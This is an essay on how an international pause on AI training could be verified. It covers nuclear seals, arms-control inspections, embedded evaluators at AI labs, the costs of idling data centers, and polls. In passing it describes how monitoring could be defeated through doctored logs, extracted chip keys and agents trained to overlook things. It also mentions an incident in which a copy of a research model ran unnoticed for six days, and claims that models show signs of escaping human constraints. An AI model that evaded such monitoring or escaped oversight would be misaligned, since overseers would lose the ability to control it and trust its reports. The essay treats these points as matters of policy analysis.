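The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons, has used seals for decades. Its classic seal is a pair of small metal cups that snap together over the ends of a wire. The wire runs through the lid of a container or the handle of a door, so nobody can open either without cutting the wire or breaking the seal. The inside of each cup has random scratches, which the agency photographs before using the seal. When inspectors bring the seal back to headquarters in Vienna, staff compare the scratches with the photograph to check that nobody has replaced it with a copy.

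Newer seals use a loop of optical fiber instead of wire. Some versions send pulses of light around the loop, record the time of any break, and can report it to Vienna remotely. Cameras in tamper-evident housings take pictures at set intervals and digitally sign each one so that inspectors can detect forgeries. The agency calls the result "continuity of knowledge". As long as the record has no gaps, inspectors do not have to remeasure all the material on every visit.

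This equipment would transfer easily to a data center, because a rack door is no harder to seal than a fuel cask, but the IAEA's detection deadlines would not. The IAEA sets them according to how long a state would need to turn each material into a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

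### North Korea in 2002 and Iran in 2022

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze plutonium production at its Yongbyon complex. IAEA inspectors lived nearby and kept seals and cameras on a reactor, a reprocessing plant and about 8,000 spent fuel rods. In December 2002, after the agreement had collapsed, North Korean staff cut the seals and disabled the cameras. The government expelled the inspectors at the end of the month and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea said it had finished extracting plutonium from the rods by that summer. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

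The seals worked, because the world knew about the breach within days. Other governments had nearly four years to respond but could not agree on effective measures. The IAEA's board reported the case to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003, but the council imposed no sanctions until 2006.

In June 2022, the IAEA's board criticized Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras and other equipment that the agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. About 40 cameras stayed because Iran's basic safeguards agreement required them. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that within three or four weeks the agency would be unable to reconstruct what had happened. The IAEA later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges and could not restore it.

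After a gap like this, inspectors could use serial numbers to count the chips again. They could not do the same with centrifuge parts, because they had never learned how many there were originally. But they could not find out what the chips had computed in the meantime. A month without cameras is long enough for several large training runs, and the only physical product would be a file that fits on a few portable drives.

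### How much warning a broken seal gives

At the site with 1,400 racks, an electronic seal could raise the alarm within minutes. The owner's technicians would need about a day to reconnect everything, and the chips could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in another three hours. If they reconnected only a tenth of the racks, the work would take two or three hours and the run about 30 hours. Either way, foreign governments would have a little over a day between the alarm and the violation. With metal seals that inspectors checked once a month, those governments might learn of the violation weeks after the run ended.

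However, crossing that limit would not by itself produce a dangerous model. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the whole site about 13 days, so other governments would have about that long to act. They will have less time as algorithms improve. They would have almost none if the danger came from a finished model, because the site could run it again on a few racks, which the owner could reconnect in an hour.

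A day is enough time for a government enforcing a pause on its own territory, because police can reach a site within an hour of an alarm and the operator knows it. But a day is much too short for enforcing a treaty between rivals if the state itself has ordered the seals broken. The draft treaty requires a state to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or destroy its chips before leaving, but North Korea's example suggests that a state determined to race ahead would do neither.

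Scher and colleagues mention stronger precautions that governments could add, including installing off switches in each other's data centers and keeping important AI hardware in third countries, which could confiscate it. A milder option would be to store only the switch trays abroad. The owner would need weeks or months to replace them, which would give other governments time to respond. But the host country could refuse to return the trays after a false alarm, and the United States and China might not find a country they both trusted to hold them.

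## On-site inspection: the arms-control record and current access to AI companies

A seal can show that somebody has opened a rack, but people have to fit the seals, check them and investigate when one breaks. Inspectors can also open a machine chosen at random, or ask a technician what ran on it last week. Governments have sent inspectors into one another's missile and chemical plants for decades. Outside evaluators began working inside American AI companies much more recently, and only by invitation.

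### What inspectors can establish by themselves

An inspector who walks through a data center can see whether the racks are disconnected, count them, and compare serial numbers with the owner's declaration. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start immediately if they had access to the sites. The inspectors would check a random sample of the declared chips. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing or fake, a random sample of *n* chips contains none of them with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, inspectors need to check about 3/*f* chips. At a site that declares 100,000 chips, 300 checks will probably expose an owner who has removed 1,000 of them. Exposing one who has removed only 100 takes about 3,000 checks. Inspectors have to choose the chips themselves and give each one the same short test they would run before sealing it.

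Inspectors can also interview employees separately and compare their accounts with each other and with the paperwork. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews to be useful for checking a wide range of claims. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggest holding them regularly and in person, because a government with something to hide may stop employees from contacting inspectors. Inspectors learn less from interviews when employees are afraid. In early 2003, many Iraqi scientists refused to talk to United Nations inspectors without a witness or a tape recorder.

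Looking at running chips tells an inspector little, because a rack training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. Wasil and colleagues say data center inspections could include activity logs and records of training runs. But they say inspections will probably detect an unauthorized run only if the chips have to keep logs, and no log on today's chips is safe from tampering by a determined owner. They name doctored logs and concealed hardware as the ways to defeat an inspection.

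### Missile inspections

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile, and the host country opened it so the inspectors could count the warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design. The two sides carried out 328 inspections in about nine years, nearly all that the treaty allowed.

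The New START visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia barred American inspectors, complaining that sanctions made it hard for its own inspectors to travel. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Wasil and colleagues offer these limited, highly structured visits as a precedent for inspecting data centers. The method worked, but when they wrote, nobody had made such a visit for four years. The war in Ukraine had more to do with that than any dispute about warhead counts. An AI treaty could lose its inspectors in the same way, for instance during a crisis over Taiwan.

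Under earlier arms-control treaties, inspectors lived at missile factories. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles that included the Soviet SS-20. The Votkinsk plant, which had assembled the SS-20, kept building the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked much the same from outside. So from July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived at Votkinsk and checked, at any hour, what left the plant in vehicles large enough to hold a missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket factory in Utah. Americans stayed at Votkinsk until December 2009 under START I, a later treaty on long-range weapons.

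Guards at a data center's gate could monitor the removal of AI chips fairly well, because a rack that weighs nearly two tons has to leave by truck. But they could not control what the racks compute. At Votkinsk, inspectors could measure a missile or X-ray its canister to tell whether it was permitted. Nobody has an equivalent test to tell whether a chip is running a chatbot or training a new model.

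### The challenge inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes much further on paper. Any of its 193 members can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member has demanded one since the convention took effect in 1997. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tons of chemicals. UN-backed investigators later concluded that it had used sarin again in 2017, but other members still did not demand a challenge inspection.

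A government that demands an inspection publicly accuses another state, may reveal what its spies know, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. An AI treaty would do better to give each side a yearly quota of short-notice visits to undeclared sites, as New START did for declared sites. Visits would then be routine, and a government would not need to justify its suspicions before requesting one.

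The convention's time limits would also be too long for data center inspections. Inspectors give at least 12 hours' notice before they land, and the host can keep them out of the disputed area for up to 108 hours afterward. Those five days are too short to empty a site with 100,000 chips, at the rate estimated earlier for removing racks, but long enough to erase the drives. The host may also cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before the inspectors enter. These measures protect trade secrets at a chemical plant without removing traces of nerve agent from the pipes, but at a data center they would block access to the computers the inspectors came to examine.

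### What UN inspectors found and missed in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, backed by sanctions. In June 1991, one team photographed trucks rushing out of a military site with parts of calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. IAEA inspectors had regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities in the 1980s without discovering this program, even though some of the secret work took place in other buildings at the same complex. UN teams later oversaw the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tons of chemical agent.

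Even with these powers, the inspectors needed four years to expose Iraq's biological weapons. Their best clue was import records showing that Iraq had bought nearly 40 tons of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, but admitted putting them into weapons only after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the programs, defected that August. The case suggests that sales records could help inspectors find hidden chips, but that the search could take too long. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s needs only a month to exceed the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

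The inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002. In less than four months they carried out about 730 inspections and found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, but the United States invaded anyway. An American-led survey later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991, mostly in secret and without convincing records. MIRI's draft treaty would avoid that mistake by counting a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction, but it would not help if a government had already decided not to believe the inspectors.

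### How long inspectors took to arrive

| Arrangement | Agreement | First inspectors | Delay | Part of the delay after entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | July 1988 | 7 months | 1 month |
| Iraq, first round | April 1991 | May 1991 | 6 weeks | Not applicable |
| START I | July 1991 | March 1995 | 3 years 7 months | 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, routine visits | January 1993 | June 1997 | 4 years 5 months | About 1 month |
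| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspections | January 1993 | Never | – | – |
| Iraq, second round | November 2002 | November 2002 | 19 days | Not applicable |
| New START | April 2010 | April 2011 | 1 year | 2 months |
| Syria | September 2013 | October 2013 | 17 days | Not applicable |

Most of the wait for inspections came while governments ratified the treaties. START I took longest among the missile treaties because the Soviet Union collapsed five months after signing it. Once a treaty was in force, inspectors arrived within three months, so MIRI's 120-day deadline for bringing chips under monitoring is reasonable at least for a first visit to the large sites. Inspectors reached Iraq and Syria within weeks because those governments faced military force, and nobody could put that kind of pressure on the United States or China. The INF Treaty is the better comparison for a crisis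 in which both leaders want a deal, and even then inspectors took seven months to arrive. Washington and Beijing could shorten the wait by agreeing to start visits before ratification.

### The proposal for whole-lab inspection

Some advocates of a slowdown think inspectors could also solve the harder problem of checking what running chips do. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an August 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk through offices and data centers, examine equipment and question employees. They could also read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything.

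With this access, the commentary argues, inspectors could enforce much more specific rules than a complete halt. They could examine the largest computing jobs and check whether AI systems are designing their successors. They could limit how long agents work without supervision, or forbid an AI system to start a training run. They could also examine post-training data and allow work on medicine or safety while blocking general improvements.

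AI Frontiers claims that inspecting AI companies needs no new technology. Companies already keep logs of their experiments, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes, so giving inspectors access would mainly mean handing over read-only accounts. This is close to right for a national pause, because a domestic company that cheats risks prosecution and any of its employees can talk to a journalist. Inspection would be much harder in a rival state that wants to cheat.

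**Faked records.** The commentary does not directly address the objection that a state could fake its records. It warns that a state could defeat monitoring devices on chips by extracting their keys or flipping bits with a laser, and it proposes human inspectors as the way around that problem. But a state willing to do that would surely be willing to edit a log file. Inspectors would have some protection because a false log has to match the power readings, the stored files, the messages between colleagues and what those colleagues say in interviews. A site with 100,000 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, and one night's records are easy to fake. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same site about 29 days, and faking a month of records would involve many more people, any of whom could talk.

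AI Frontiers answers the concern that inspections would leak secrets by pointing out that AI companies already leak them. Employees change jobs and post breakthroughs on internal chat, foreign governments can bribe or coerce them, and hackers can get in through networking software or tampered hardware. This is true, but an inspector with full access would see nearly everything, far more than a spy does. The commentary also notes that Russian and American inspectors counted warheads by hand for two decades, but they did so under rules that hid the warheads' design. Inspecting a whole AI lab would show a rival the equivalent of that design. A pause would reduce the damage, because neither side could legally use what it learned, but if the treaty collapsed, each would restart with the other's best methods.

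The proposed way to find hidden projects is to start from chipmakers' records and then add satellite and electricity data, much like the search in MIRI's draft treaty. This is the right method, and Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret data centers, but the smuggling cases show that it would take time and leave gaps. The commentary compares a secret training run to a plane trying to take off without an air traffic controller noticing. That comparison works for a company under inspection, but a secret project would be somewhere else, perhaps in an organization that had never registered as an AI developer, an evasion that Wasil and colleagues list.

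AI agents produce far more activity than people can read. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct a single intrusion from more than 17,000 logged events, and a frontier company's whole output is vastly larger. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors direct the company's own agents, or trusted outside ones, to search the records and pass suspicious items to people. Outside agents would be safer, since a cheating company could train its own to overlook things. With either kind, people could still miss something important. OpenAI's staff had full access to their own systems in summer 2026, yet they let the test continue after the June alert and overlooked one running copy of the research model for six days.

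If either country refused inspectors, the commentary's fallback would be export controls and sabotage, such as poisoning the other side's training data or attacking its chips with malware. These might slow a rival down, but they could also start the conflict that a treaty is supposed to prevent. Whole-lab inspection is most promising when added to a shutdown of the largest training sites. Inspectors could then focus on the smaller amount of computing still running, and a lab could hide less by faking a log.

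### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The nearest thing to whole-lab inspection today is METR's "employee-like access" at Anthropic, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15. METR is the nonprofit that also investigated the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so it lets outsiders see the information and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

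By then METR was about two months into an eleven-week assessment, ending on October 29, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff and fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used free computing from Anthropic. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

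The visit turned up information that outsiders could not have known. In its public August report, Anthropic had said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below a doubling and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. After seeing this and other internal data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR also wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A government that wanted to order a pause before an accident would need this kind of information.

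METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR said this left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Whole-lab inspection would face a similar obstacle, since the US government will hardly want to show Chinese inspectors details that a company withholds from its American competitors.

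OpenAI followed on November 16 with narrower agreements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot and says Transluce's access is not "employee-like". Goodfire will study the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

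| | Whole-lab proposal | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Americans and Chinese, in each other's companies | Six staff of an American nonprofit | Nonprofit staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Access | Sites, staff, code, logs and messages | Similar to the company's own risk teams | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Not specified | Redactions within set categories | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

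OpenAI's terms would be a serious problem for anyone checking a halt. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo cannot publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Interviews are among the few checks that do not depend on the company's records, but this rule gives the company some control over them too. The assessors can still say publicly when a restriction weakened their conclusions, and Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised in September.

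Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. That is a good reason to place evaluators inside AI companies. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

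Both companies chose to let evaluators in and could presumably stop. No law gives METR a right of entry, although Anthropic has set itself a deadline of December 15, 2026 to propose how governments could support such work. So far, METR lists only American companies as past partners in its risk assessments (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon). In a national pause, evaluators who already know a company's systems could begin checking them on the first day. In a pause that included China, Beijing would have little reason to accept the findings of an American nonprofit whose evidence an American company had redacted.

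### How many inspectors a halt would need

Suppose a treaty requires inspectors around the clock at 100 large data centers. A year has 8,760 hours, and an inspector who works 220 eight-hour days covers 1,760 of them, so keeping one person on duty takes about five people. A reasonable minimum is four on duty at a time: two walking the halls together, one watching the cameras and power readings, and one going through the job logs. That makes 20 inspectors per site and 2,000 in all, not counting interpreters, analysts and managers. The INF Treaty allowed more than that at Votkinsk, where 30 people could watch a single plant.

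The IAEA has roughly 280 inspectors for the whole world, and they spend about 14,000 days a year in the field. The table compares them with three ways of covering the 100 sites:

| Arrangement at 100 sites | Inspectors | Compared with the IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Four people always on duty | 2,000 | 7 times as many |
| Two people always on duty | 1,000 | 3 to 4 times as many |
| Sealed sites, with a monthly three-day visit by a team of four | About 290 | About the same |

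The last row assumes 14,400 days of visits a year and the IAEA's average of 50 field days per inspector. Sealing the racks would therefore cut the number of inspectors by a factor of seven, although someone would still have to respond quickly when a seal signaled a break.

Staffing an AI inspectorate would be harder than funding it. At $250,000 a person, 2,000 inspectors would cost $500 million a year, less than 0.1% of what the world's AI chips would cost at MIRI's price. But most of the people who understand a large AI cluster work for the companies under inspection. The United States faced a similar shortage in January 1988, when it created an agency to carry out the INF inspections. The agency had its teams ready by July, largely because it could borrow officers and linguists from the armed forces. An AI inspectorate might start the same way, with engineers from national laboratories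 and military computing centers.

The burden would also fall unevenly. Only three of the 60 or so largest AI data centers are in China. If that proportion held for 100 sites, about five would be in China, and the United States could inspect them with 100 people. China would have to find many hundreds of English-speaking inspectors, and the United States would have to let them live beside its most valuable computers.

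Whole-lab inspection would also require more inspectors, with rarer skills. METR needed two and a half people for eleven weeks to answer one question at one cooperative company. Continuously reviewing ten such questions at each of ten companies would take about 250 equally skilled people, nearly as many as the IAEA's entire inspectorate. Each question would take longer if the inspectors could not assume that the records were genuine.

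## Political cost: polls, economic figures and the positions of governments

Leaving AI computers idle would cost far more than inspecting them. A government ordering a halt would also have to consider voters, companies and foreign rivals.

### What an idle gigawatt costs

Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) describes AI as an engine of American economic growth and reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. That figure indicates how much the owners have at stake, but a halt would not destroy the data centers. The loss would depend mainly on how long the chips stood idle, because they become obsolete within a few years even if unused.

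Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. The table is based on a total of $55 billion and on the assumptions that the Nvidia equipment lasts four years and everything else fifteen, that investors expect a return of 8% a year, and that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

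| Item | Calculation | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and networking lose value | $35 billion over 4 years | $24 million |
| Buildings, power and cooling equipment lose value | $20 billion over 15 years | $4 million |
| Investors go without a return | 8% a year on $55 billion | $12 million |
| The site saves electricity | 24 million kilowatt-hours at 8 cents | −$2 million |
| Total | | About $38 million |

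Lost rent comes to a similar figure. At the power use assumed earlier, a gigawatt runs about 770,000 H100s. At $2 an hour each, roughly the market price in 2025, they would earn $37 million a day. The close match is partly luck, since rental prices move a lot and newer chips earn more per watt.

A government could therefore afford to compensate the owner of one such site if a false alarm stopped it for a day. A year's shutdown would cost about $14 billion, a quarter of what the site cost to build. At $55 billion a gigawatt, the four companies' $650 billion would buy nearly 12 gigawatts, and idling all of it would cost about $450 million a day, or $160 billion a year, around half a percent of American economic output. This estimate overstates the cost by including some money spent on ordinary servers and warehouses, but it also leaves out older sites and customers' losses.

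A pause on training alone would cost much less in idle equipment, because owners could still use the same chips to run existing models, as MIRI's draft treaty allows. Investors would still lose much of what they had expected to earn from better models, and share prices would fall as soon as they realized it. Even without a ban, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value on January 27, 2025, because a Chinese company, DeepSeek, had built a strong model cheaply. Nvidia made up about 8% of the S&P 500 share index in late 2025, so ordinary savers with index funds would also lose money in a crash. Share prices are a poor measure of real damage, since they can recover within days of a false alarm, but voters would see the fall in their retirement accounts before they saw any benefit from the halt.

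The harm to users is the hardest to estimate. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau 2026) reports that a majority of Americans say they use AI at least once a day. When Anthropic withdrew Fable in June, most customers could switch to another model the same evening. A general shutdown would stop the alternatives too, so it would do more harm than the June order multiplied by the number of models.

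### Slowing, stopping and shutting down in the polls

Most Americans think AI is advancing too fast. In February 2026, 63% held this view and 2% thought progress was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64% in late September, from a poll of 2,140 adults with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. The overall figure hardly changed between the two polls, although the Anthropic order and the Hugging Face break-in both happened in that time. The comparison is rough because 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", an option the later poll seems not to have offered.

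People who want AI to slow down do not necessarily want it to stop, and poll results depend heavily on the wording of the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) let people choose among four speeds. Common Dreams reports that Data for Progress, a progressive firm, polled people on a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. Fox News mentioned competition with China in its question.

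| Poll | Who answered | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | What AI companies should do about their pace | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | A pause on advanced AI until a new regulator sets rules, with a ban on superintelligence | More than two-thirds in favor |
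| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% opposed |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Registered voters | Taking care, or moving fast to stay ahead | 8 in 10 for care, 2 in 10 for speed |

Fewer than a third of people choose to stop AI development when polls also offer a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Support for a pause more than doubles when the question ties the pause to new rules and combines it with a ban on superintelligence. A government would probably do better to announce the conditions for ending a pause than to announce an indefinite one.

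Pollsters have asked less about shutdown powers. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) finds that voters of both parties want companies to build the most powerful systems only if someone can shut those systems down. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and it asked whether an off switch should exist, not who should control it. In Labow's poll, only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to handle it well. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. An administration could therefore have strong public support for holding a shutdown power but still face deep suspicion whenever it used that power.

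These questions also don't mention what respondents would personally lose in a halt. Quinnipiac found that 86% support independent safety standards even if they slow AI development, but most people would lose nothing they now have if new models came out more slowly. Pollsters could test support better by asking whether people would go a year without a tool they use at work, or accept a fall in their savings. The issue also matters less to voters than these majorities suggest. According to Boudreau, only 16% name AI as a policy priority. That is more than twice the proportion in December 2025, but still far below the proportions for the cost of living and jobs.

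### Moratoria as evidence of behavior

Opposition to data centers is stronger and already affects policy. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center in their area, including 48% who strongly oppose one. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) found majorities for both views.

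Governor Greg Abbott of Texas imposed a moratorium on new data center projects in August 2026, citing the strain on the state's grid. In November 2025, he had celebrated a $40 billion Google investment and called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" (Tangermann 2026, *Texas Governor Suddenly Turns on Data Centers as Backlash Grows*). The governor of New York, a Democrat, had already issued an executive order against AI data centers. These decisions are better evidence than polls because the governors gave up investment and risked angering large companies. The decisions suggest that politicians in both parties can now stop construction without expecting voters to punish them.

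A moratorium on new sites is still very different from a halt, because it leaves every running chip in place and takes no service away from anyone. The motives for supporting the two also differ. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that support for statewide moratoria weakens if companies promise to pay the related electricity costs and limit harm to the local environment. People who object to higher bills and noise could therefore drop their opposition without any change in the AI. A government that wanted a pause for safety reasons could count on their support against new campuses, but perhaps not against existing ones where their neighbors work.

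### The employees' letter and the companies' interests

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, as AI Frontiers notes. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years, partly because so many senior people had signed.

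The letter does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause". They want the option of one later, with a third party to check that their competitors have slowed too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has a similar position. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that he has discussed such tools with the White House, for the government to use in the future if needed. On the same day as the letter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took a nearly opposite position, arguing that giving everyone access to powerful AI would protect people from a few companies and governments controlling it.

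In a September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly's website, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws called on AI companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. Even a voluntary framework would probably have to involve the federal government because of the antitrust risk.

Companies and investors have been much less welcoming of government rules that might bind them. Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, backs candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic's bill would require officials to go to court before blocking a model. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that even the AI Kill Switch Act would depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies.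 The July letter is therefore good evidence that the companies would accept a slowdown that binds their rivals equally, but weak evidence that any of them would accept an order addressed to it alone.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump has said different things about AI risk and regulation. The Associated Press reported on September 14, 2026, that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". He held a summit with AI company leaders at the end of that month and announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", on October 4. In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

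China is the most consistent part of Trump's argument. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that he resists a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. Voters seem less worried about this; in the same poll, about eight in ten called it highly important to keep AI under human control, but slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Trump could probably defend a joint halt to the public as a deal with Beijing, but a halt without China would contradict what he has told them.

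Chinese officials have also begun to discuss the danger more openly. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better ones, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay makes it safe for Chinese officials to raise the subject, which they would have to do before any negotiation. But it doesn't commit the government to anything, and a country that trails in AI has an interest in persuading the leading country to stop.

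Official talks have produced few commitments. American and Chinese diplomats discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The agreement did not limit AI training or give anyone the right to inspect a data center.

### Why stopping alone costs more

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The gap may have shrunk since then. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available American models on December 3, 2026. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. These comparisons omit unreleased models, so the American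 lead may be longer.

If the United States stops for a year while China continues at its previous pace, the world's most advanced AI stops improving until China catches up. The last column divides the $160 billion calculated above for a year of idle capacity by the months of delay.

| Who stops for a year | American lead at the start | Delay to the world's frontier | Position at the end | American cost per month of delay |
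|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 months | 6 months | China 6 months ahead | $27 billion |
| United States | 3 months | 3 months | China 9 months ahead | $53 billion |
| Both | 6 or 3 months | 12 months | Unchanged | $13 billion |

The money is the smaller part of the difference. A government that stopped alone would lose money while its rival overtook it, and it would face pressure to restart long before the year was over. China might advance more slowly without new American models to learn from, which would make the outcomes in the first two rows somewhat less bad. The third row assumes that nobody else catches up within the year. Scher and colleagues think the next closest country would need perhaps a couple of years to do so.

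Companies face the same problem among themselves, which explains why the July letter asks for government involvement. A pause by one company might last only until its customers and best researchers moved to a competitor. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes similar losses between countries, since firms outside the treaty could undercut those inside it, and a few relocated researchers could greatly help a small program. To encourage countries to join, the team proposes letting members use the coalition's computers for approved work and having wealthier members help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out would lose access to chips and face import bans on their AI services.

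Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would still lose its lead in a broader sense under a joint halt. The country would give up more than China because it would have to stop using its much larger computing capacity to train better models.

### If a country refuses

Under MIRI's draft treaty, members would first respond to a state trying to build superintelligence with sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. If these failed or there was no time for them, Article XII would permit "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. These actions could target countries that had never signed the treaty or had left it.

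Under the article, a member would need credible evidence, and its action would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The member would have to publish a statement, as soon as security allowed, naming the targets and the conditions for stopping. It could not use the threat as an excuse to seize territory or replace a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review each action.

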